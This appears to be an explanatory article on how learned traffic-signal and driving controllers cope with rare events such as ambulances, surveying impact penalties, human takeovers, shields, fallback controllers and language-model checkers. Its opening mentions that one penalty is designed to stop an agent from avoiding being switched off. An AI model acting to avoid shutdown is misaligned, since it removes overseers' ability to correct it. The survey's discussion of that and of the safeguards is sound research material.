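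An auxiliary goal of moving ambulances quickly would not help, because releasing the ambulance would improve the controller's prospects on that goal, and the formula penalises improvements as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that an agent would also be penalised for improving its prospects by avoiding being switched off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a penalty that counts only negative changes. That would remove the penalty for releasing the ambulance, but holding it would still not be penalised.

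An earlier kind of penalty compared the present with the starting state, so it also penalised changes the agent had not caused and gave the agent a reason to prevent them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows the drawback with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing stops this interference, but it also removes any reason to prevent a death that would happen without the agent.

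A designer can choose a better baseline than keeping the current green. If the baseline is the old fixed-time plan, the penalty pulls the controller towards a plan that gives every road a green within about a minute and a half. If the baseline is a plan with preemption, the penalty applies to holding an ambulance, but such a plan exists only if someone has already thought of ambulances.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. They regard designing safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. Braking to a halt can also be the wrong choice, because a stationary car can block an ambulance, as robotaxis have done at emergency scenes. On a narrow street, the car may need to drive on to the next gap to let the ambulance pass,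 but a planner that minimises the car's own collision risk could reject that move.

The same problem affects newer methods that adjust the penalty automatically. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that makes an agent more cautious after each harmful outcome. Its guarantee requires that falling back on the baseline action eventually prevents harm. If the baseline action is to hold the ambulance, each delayed patient would make the controller more likely to hold the next ambulance.

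Penalties that target a known harm can also discourage useful help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours cut the share that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a cue to ask the designer for feedback. A cleaning robot can stop and wait for the answer, but a traffic-signal controller has to show some combination of lights in the meantime, which may hold up an ambulance.

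### Learning from the people who take over

A traffic operator who notices a trapped ambulance can change the lights without knowing anything about the reward function. That decision provides information that the designers left out of the reward function. The simplest way to use it is to train the policy to copy the operator's action, but people often step in late.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. The paper's method bases the reward on when a human takes over. The action just before a takeover gets −1 and every other action gets 0, so RL learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers. On simulated tasks, the method performed on average two to three times as well as the best methods that copy the corrections.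 It also worked on a real robot arm.

Suppose an operator steps in after an ambulance has waited a minute, during which the policy made twelve decisions. Only the twelfth gets the reward of −1, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the first still has a return of about −0.9, so training also discourages the early decisions. This works only if the policy can observe the ambulance. The method also assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the policy is doing badly. If an operator watching dozens of junctions misses an ambulance, the decisions that kept it waiting get a reward of 0, the same as good decisions.

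Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used recordings of human takeovers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars drive themselves under human supervision, and each recording covers the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. After filtering, 11,162 recordings remained. Before filtering, 35.8 percent of takeovers involved navigation, 33.5 percent lane changes and 22.3 percent avoiding obstacles.

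To allow for late reactions, the researchers made copies of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also added variations on the car's own plans, because some takeovers were unnecessary and some of the earlier corrections would have taken the car off the road. A second network learned to score all these paths. In the six seconds before a takeover, the highest-scoring path replaced the recorded one as the training example if it was clearly better, which happened in about a third of cases. When the researchers dropped these restrictions and replaced far more of the recorded paths, the results got worse.

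They tested the retrained model in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers.

| Model | All scenes: success | Left turns across oncoming traffic: success |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.9% | 42.6% |
| Trained to copy the drivers | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| Trained on the selected paths | 81.6% | 72.3% |

Failures fell from 171 to 108, a substantial improvement from data the cars were already recording. But the other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the test car did. Any valid path without a collision counted as a success, even if the car blocked an ambulance. Ren and colleagues leave extremely rare cases to future work, in which they plan to generate scenarios.

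Other researchers already generate some of the data. *TakeAD* (2025) runs a rule-based expert alongside the learned driver in simulation and lets the expert take over when, for example, it predicts a collision. This produces many takeovers, but only for events that the rules cover. *CoReVLA* (2025) puts people in an immersive simulator, where they can react to events that no rule covers, though someone still has to build the scenes. *DTCCL* (2025) starts from real takeovers on autonomous buses and varies the surrounding traffic to create safe and unsafe versions of each. Its planning scores were 48.6 percent better than those from retraining directly on the takeovers.

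All these methods need the event to happen first, on the road or in a simulator. Suppose there are 100 kinds of rare event, and each happens at a given junction once in ten years on average. If the events are independent, operators at one junction would meet about ten kinds in the first year and 63 in the first decade. A city that pooled the takeovers from 100 such junctions would probably meet all 100 kinds within a year. Pooling means operators don't have to correct the same omission separately at every junction, but the first ambulance still depends on an operator noticing it in time.

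## Safeguards outside the learned policy

Retraining on human takeovers starts only after a controller has gone wrong in front of somebody. A city can instead leave the policy as it is and install an override, which can replace the policy's action before the lights change. Preemption and SignalClaw's dispatcher take over whenever a detector reports an ambulance. Other overrides examine every action:

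1. The policy proposes an action, such as a green light for the north-south road.
2. A checker compares the proposal with a rule, a model of the surroundings or a description of the scene.
3. If the proposal passes, the signal controller carries it out. If it fails, the checker substitutes another action.
4. If the checker gives no usable answer, a fallback takes over. This may be the policy's original proposal or a simpler controller.

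The policy needs no retraining, and its reward function can still leave out ambulances. But the checker needs a way to detect the ambulance and a rule that gives it priority.

### A rule that plans ahead

A *shield* is an override that blocks any action that would break a formally stated safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A controller trained to save heating energy opens and closes the inlet valve. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

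A checker that waited until the tank was almost full would act too late, because the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens, and up to 6 litres could flow in during that time while none flowed out. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, which keeps the level from rising past 99 litres in those three seconds. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve was allowed to open again.

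Nobody has to work out these limits by hand. Software derives them by treating control as a game between the controller and its surroundings. On each turn the surroundings make any move that a simplified model of the tank permits, and then the controller acts. The winning region, $W$, contains every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. In state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows the actions

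$$\{\,a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\,\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second. The shield blocks an action only if the model permits some course of events in which that action leads to a violation, so it interferes as little as the rule allows.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the policy's choice. Correction also works for a policy that has already been trained. If the shield corrects choices during training, it has to stay in place after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

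Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car that learned to drive round a block. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change how well the agent played.

Like a strict priority order, a shield needs no weight. A shield at the junction could enforce the rule that an ambulance gets a green light within 60 seconds of stopping. Suppose every green lasts at least 10 seconds and is followed by 3 seconds of yellow. If the controller switches from one road to another while the ambulance waits on a third, the ambulance must wait at least 16 more seconds, made up of 3 seconds of yellow, 10 of green and 3 more of yellow. The shield must therefore block any such switch once the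 ambulance has waited more than 44 seconds.

A shield can only enforce a rule that is achievable. If a junction has four phases of at least 13 seconds each, a road may have to wait at least 39 seconds while the other three take their turns, so no shield could guarantee every road a green within 30 seconds.

The guarantee also lasts only as long as the world behaves like the model. If the surroundings do something that the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. Suppose the model of the junction permits only one ambulance at a time. If a second arrived on the crossing road, a shield built this way would no longer protect either ambulance. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main drawback of their method and argue that it is unavoidable.

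A shield could also strictly enforce the kind of general limit that Satheesh and Powell's algorithm kept only on average. For example, it could ensure that no road with a waiting vehicle stays red for more than 60 seconds. A much shorter limit would force the lights to cycle quickly all day for the sake of a rare event.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another kind of override switches the learned controller off and replaces it with an older one. Google uses this safeguard, among others, in cooling its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies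 its safety constraints.

Google's data centre cooling system may not count as reinforcement learning (RL). ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* uses the term, but Gamble and Gao never do, and a system could choose actions from predictions, as this one does, without RL. The safeguards would suit an RL controller just as well.

The cloud software checks each action against limits that the data centre's operators wrote, and the control system on site then checks it against its own limits. The software also estimates its confidence in every possible action and discards those with low confidence. If the learned controller breaks a constraint anyway, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time.

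Google also confined the controller to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. The savings still grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the backup took over, so their account shows that the controller performed well with the safeguards in place, but not how much harm the safeguards prevented.

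A backup has to be better than the policy at handling the event that triggers the switch. In the SignalClaw simulations, ambulances waited far longer under a fixed timer than under the deep Q-network. The timer is the obvious backup at a junction because engineers understand it completely, but switching to it in an emergency would make ambulances wait longer unless preemption was also working.

Something also has to trigger the switch. Google's monitors check for violations of human-written constraints. A held ambulance doesn't violate a constraint on queues or waiting times until the delay is long, so a monitor with only those constraints would leave the learned policy in control.

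### Learned cruise control in Tennessee

In November 2022, a research consortium put 100 cars with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the largest deployment, as of 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. The consortium wanted to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when drivers brake and accelerate more than they need to.

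*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of Toyota, Nissan and Cadillac cars. A central server suggested target speeds, and a controller in each car combined them with readings from the car's own sensors and overrode the factory cruise control. The team tried both hand-designed and RL-trained controllers.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for an RL controller developed for this stretch of road. At each step it is

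$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar E_t \;-\; 0.02\,a_t^2 \;-\; 0.6\,\mathbb{1}\big[h_t\notin[h_t^{\min},h_t^{\max}]\big] \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

$\bar E_t$ is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it, $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $h_t$ is the gap to the car ahead and $v_t$ is the car's speed. The third term is a fixed penalty for a gap outside the permitted range. The last term discourages large gaps and applies only when the gap is above 10 metres and the speed is above 1 metre per second. Without the gap terms, the car could save fuel by falling far behind or by stopping, much like the cars that stopped on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' highway merge.

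The reward has no term for a crash. A filter outside the policy deals with that risk by estimating the time to collision:

$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{h_t}{\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v_t+1-v_t^{\text{lead}}}$$

The formula slightly overstates the car's own speed to leave a margin. If the result is six seconds or less, the filter overrides the policy and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the denominator is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5, so the filter brakes if the gap shrinks to 30 metres. The reward reflects this indirectly, because the penalty for leaving the permitted range trains the policy to avoid triggering the filter.

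The filter works when a car ahead slows down, but it may not work when one has broken down in the lane. At 30 metres per second, the formula requires braking to begin 210 metres before a stationary car, and stopping at that rate takes 150 metres. Lee and colleagues report that the sensors can detect a car ahead at a maximum of roughly 80 to 100 metres. A car that began braking at the same rate 100 metres away would hit the stationary car at about 17 metres per second. If the cars on the highway used the same settings, the driver or the car's factory safety systems would have had to prevent that collision.

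A further override forces the car to accelerate when the gap ahead exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. This stops the car from falling too far behind in ordinary traffic. But the override would also speed the car up if the road ahead were empty because police were holding traffic for an ambulance.

The automation controlled only speed, so a person in each car had to steer, watch the road and handle events like these. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team trained more than 150 drivers and ran the test in the morning rush hour for five days. The table shows how the Google and Tennessee teams dealt with rare events outside the objective. The last entry is inferred from what the automation could not do.

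| System | Rare event | What handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | A proposed action would break a limit. | Checks in the cloud and on site |
| Data-centre cooling | The software has little confidence in an action. | The software discards the action. |
| Data-centre cooling | The controller has already broken a limit. | Automatic move to a neutral state |
| Data-centre cooling | Operators no longer want AI control. | Conventional rules on site |
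| Highway test | The car gets too close to the one ahead. | Filter that brakes |
| Highway test | An ambulance, debris or a closed lane requires steering or judgement. | The driver |

In simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues found that the learned controller cut fuel use noticeably even when only 4 percent of vehicles had it. Average fuel economy improved by more than 15 percent on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. The larger gaps also reduced the number of vehicles the road could carry. Jang and colleagues also discuss smoother traffic in deployment, but the 15 percent figure comes from simulation.

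The test covered at most 500 car-mornings (100 cars on five mornings), which is too few to show how the safeguards perform in rare events. Even with no incidents, the $3/N$ rule would show only that the incident rate is below 0.6 percent of car-mornings.

### A language model that reviews each decision

Shields and filters apply rules already expressed as logic or numbers. A language model can instead compare a proposed action with a written description of the scene. iLLM-TSC (Pang et al., 2024) adds GPT-4 to an RL signal controller in this way. Its prompt contains the model's role, hints, a description of the junction, a sequence of reasoning steps and an answer format.

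The description includes the policy's proposed phase, the number of cars waiting and any movements with an emergency vehicle. One of the four hints is that emergency vehicles have priority at junctions. If the model fails three times to answer in the right format, the junction carries out the policy's proposed phase.

Pang and colleagues compared the system with other controllers at one simulated junction. They repeated the test with degraded communication, in which each reading had a 20 percent chance of being lost and the readings that arrived contained noise. ADLight and SARL-TSC are RL controllers that don't treat emergency vehicles specially, while EMVLight includes them in its reward. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

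| Controller | Normal: ordinary vehicles | Normal: emergency vehicles | Degraded: ordinary vehicles | Degraded: emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADLight | 18.6 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| iLLM-TSC | 16.4 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |

SARL-TSC had the shortest ordinary waits under normal conditions but made emergency vehicles wait more than twice as long as ordinary ones. iLLM-TSC cut the emergency wait by 63 percent compared with SARL-TSC but added about two seconds to the ordinary wait. EMVLight did slightly better for emergency vehicles under normal conditions.

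Some of the percentages in the paper's text don't match its table. According to the text, EMVLight's ordinary waits under normal conditions were 19.4 percent longer than iLLM-TSC's, but the table gives 17.4 and 16.4, a difference of only 6 percent. The 19.4 percent probably comes from the wrong half of the table, because in the degraded results 17.0 is 19.4 percent less than 21.1. The text also gives a 35 percent cut in emergency waiting compared with EMVLight under degraded communication, but the table's figures of 13.0 and 9.5 seconds amount to a 27 percent cut. The main claim, a 17.5 percent cut in ordinary waiting compared with ADLight under degraded communication, matches the table.

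These corrections don't change how the controllers rank, but the emergency figures are still uncertain. Almost all of them are whole or half seconds, which suggests that each is an average over very few vehicles. iLLM-TSC's emergency wait also fell from 11.5 to 9.5 seconds when communication got worse. Losing data is unlikely to help an ambulance, so a two-second difference may be due to chance.

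### Cameras and written rules

iLLM-TSC depends on some other system to report the emergency vehicle. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonLight*, take that information from cameras. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the view from each direction, including any emergency vehicles or blocked lanes. A language model then combines these descriptions with a summary of the sensor readings, the traffic rules and the phase that the RL policy proposes. It either keeps that phase or picks another.

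The researchers trained the RL policy only on routine traffic, with a reward for short average waits, and did not retrain it. They tested the system in simulations modelled on two real junctions, a crossroads in Hong Kong and a T-junction in Massy, France. The table shows average waits in seconds. It includes UniTSA, another RL controller without cameras, and VLMLight, which relies mainly on images.

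| Controller | Hong Kong: emergency | Hong Kong: ordinary | France: emergency | France: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 53.2 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| UniTSA | 5.2 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| RL policy alone | 13.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| VLMLight | 2.6 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| ReasonLight | 1.5 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

Adding the checker cut emergency vehicles' waits by 89 percent in Hong Kong and 79 percent in France, letting ambulances through almost without stopping. Ordinary vehicles waited only 1.2 seconds longer in Hong Kong and 2.2 seconds longer in France. In a separate test, ordinary vehicles' waits rose from 11.1 seconds with no emergency vehicles to 13.1 seconds with five.

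Comparing the checker only with the RL policy alone somewhat overstates its benefit. In Hong Kong, emergency vehicles waited 5.2 seconds under UniTSA, even though nothing in its inputs identified them, so part of the RL policy's 13.2-second wait seems specific to that policy. The samples also look small, since ReasonLight's emergency waits in Hong Kong averaged 1.5 seconds with a spread of 1.8.

The model took about four seconds to make each decision. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 56 metres in that time, and a junction that chooses a phase every five seconds would have no time for a second attempt if the first answer was unusable. Street traffic, unlike a simulator, can't be paused while the model runs. Preemption and a shield respond almost at once because they don't generate text.

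The software checks only that the phase chosen by the language model is available at that moment, and otherwise uses the RL policy's choice. It can't tell whether the language model's choice makes sense. If the vision model mistakes a white van for an ambulance, the junction may stop a busy road for it. If the language model gives no usable answer while a real ambulance waits, the software falls back on the RL policy, which doesn't account for such events and which the language model was meant to correct.

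*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier systems of this kind, including iLLM-TSC. It argues that language models tend to invent facts in emergencies and that reasoning at the same length about every decision is wasteful. The paper's controller reasons at length only when an emergency vehicle is at the junction or due to pass through it. It also looks up written guidance that another language model has distilled from experts' responses to past emergencies.

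### Has the omission only moved?

These checkers may only have moved the problem from the reward to the prompt. The iLLM-TSC prompt includes the rule that emergency vehicles have priority, and in the trial without the hints, GPT-4 gave priority to the busiest movement. A designer who never thought of ambulances would have left them out of both the prompt and the reward.

Pang and colleagues tested this objection more systematically by removing parts of ReasonLight's prompt at the Hong Kong junction while keeping the camera descriptions and basic traffic rules. The decision guidelines set priorities, such as serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements. The reasoning chain has the model compare the policy's proposal with the scene before answering. The table also includes the RL policy alone for comparison.

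| What the checker's prompt contained | Ordinary wait (seconds) | Emergency wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker, RL policy alone | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Answer format only | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Answer format and guidelines | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Answer format, guidelines and reasoning chain | 12.7 | 1.5 |

Without the guidelines and the reasoning chain, the checker saved emergency vehicles less than two seconds and made ordinary vehicles wait 73 percent longer than under the RL policy alone. The model was given a description of the ambulance, and its training data presumably included plenty of text about ambulances, but most of the benefit came only after people had written guidelines stating what mattered. Nobody tested the reasoning chain without the guidelines, so the table can't show how much it would have helped on its own.

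Supporters of these systems can reply that a language model's general knowledge covers events that no designer listed. The best evidence for this is a test in which Pang and colleagues blocked one approach to the Hong Kong junction for 50 seconds. The RL policy was trained on traffic without closures. It could observe the growing queue but not the barrier, so it could waste green time on cars that could not move.

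ReasonLight cut the average wait from 20.5 to 16.7 seconds and the wait for emergency vehicles from 29.6 to 6.1 seconds. VLMLight cut the emergency wait to 6.7 seconds but hardly improved the average. The prompt contained no example of a closed road, and the researchers did not retrain anything, so the system adapted to a situation that was new to the policy.

However, the guidelines already mentioned avoiding blocked movements, and the vision model's job included reporting blocked lanes. The test shows that a short general instruction can cover a particular closure without an example, which is useful, but someone still had to anticipate blocked roads to write that instruction.

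The road closure also tests something different from the ambulance. A reward based on waiting time already favours skipping a blocked road, because a green light there shortens nobody's wait. The policy only lacked the information that the road was blocked, which the cameras supplied. With the ambulance, the policy lacks both information about the scene and a priority, because how many drivers should wait for one patient can't be determined from even a perfect description of the scene. The results with the shortest prompt suggest that these models did not reliably supply that priority on their own.

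A case of lost sensor data also gives the reply some support. In one of iLLM-TSC's illustrated cases, missing readings led the RL policy to choose a phase for two nearly empty movements while 21 vehicles waited on another. GPT-4 identified a reading as faulty and served the longer queue, though none of the hints mentioned lost data. Here too, the language model supplied a fact without changing the goal of shorter waits.

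Better models may need less prompting. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the same prompt. Both models, and the Qwen3 family that ReasonLight uses, are now far behind the strongest models. Zou and colleagues' results with Traffic-R1, which had no training examples of emergencies, also suggest this. A fair test would use a recent model, fix the prompt in advance and then let people outside the team choose the events. Some of those events should require a priority that neither the prompt nor the reward contains.

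Li and colleagues chose not to rely on general knowledge alone. They trained their language model with a reward that includes the emergency vehicle's waiting time, $W_t$, alongside the queue length, $Q_t$:

$$r_t=\lambda_1\,\frac{Q_t-Q_{t+1}}{Q_{t+1}}+\lambda_2\,\frac{\tau-W_t}{W_t+\gamma}$$

The second part is positive while the wait is below the threshold $\tau$ and negative above it. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two parts, and $\gamma$ is a constant in the denominator, not a discount factor. Li and colleagues report that their system cut emergency waiting by 83 percent on average compared with other methods on three simulated road networks with 17 to 177 junctions. Because the event is back in the reward, someone again has to choose its weight.

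Omissions are still easier to find and fix in a prompt than in a reward function. A fire officer who could not read a reward function could read a page of instructions and notice that fire engines are missing. An engineer could then add a sentence the same afternoon without retraining the policy, though the whole system would need testing again. The added sentence would still not specify how long forty cars should wait when there is only about a 50% chance that the camera has detected an ambulance.
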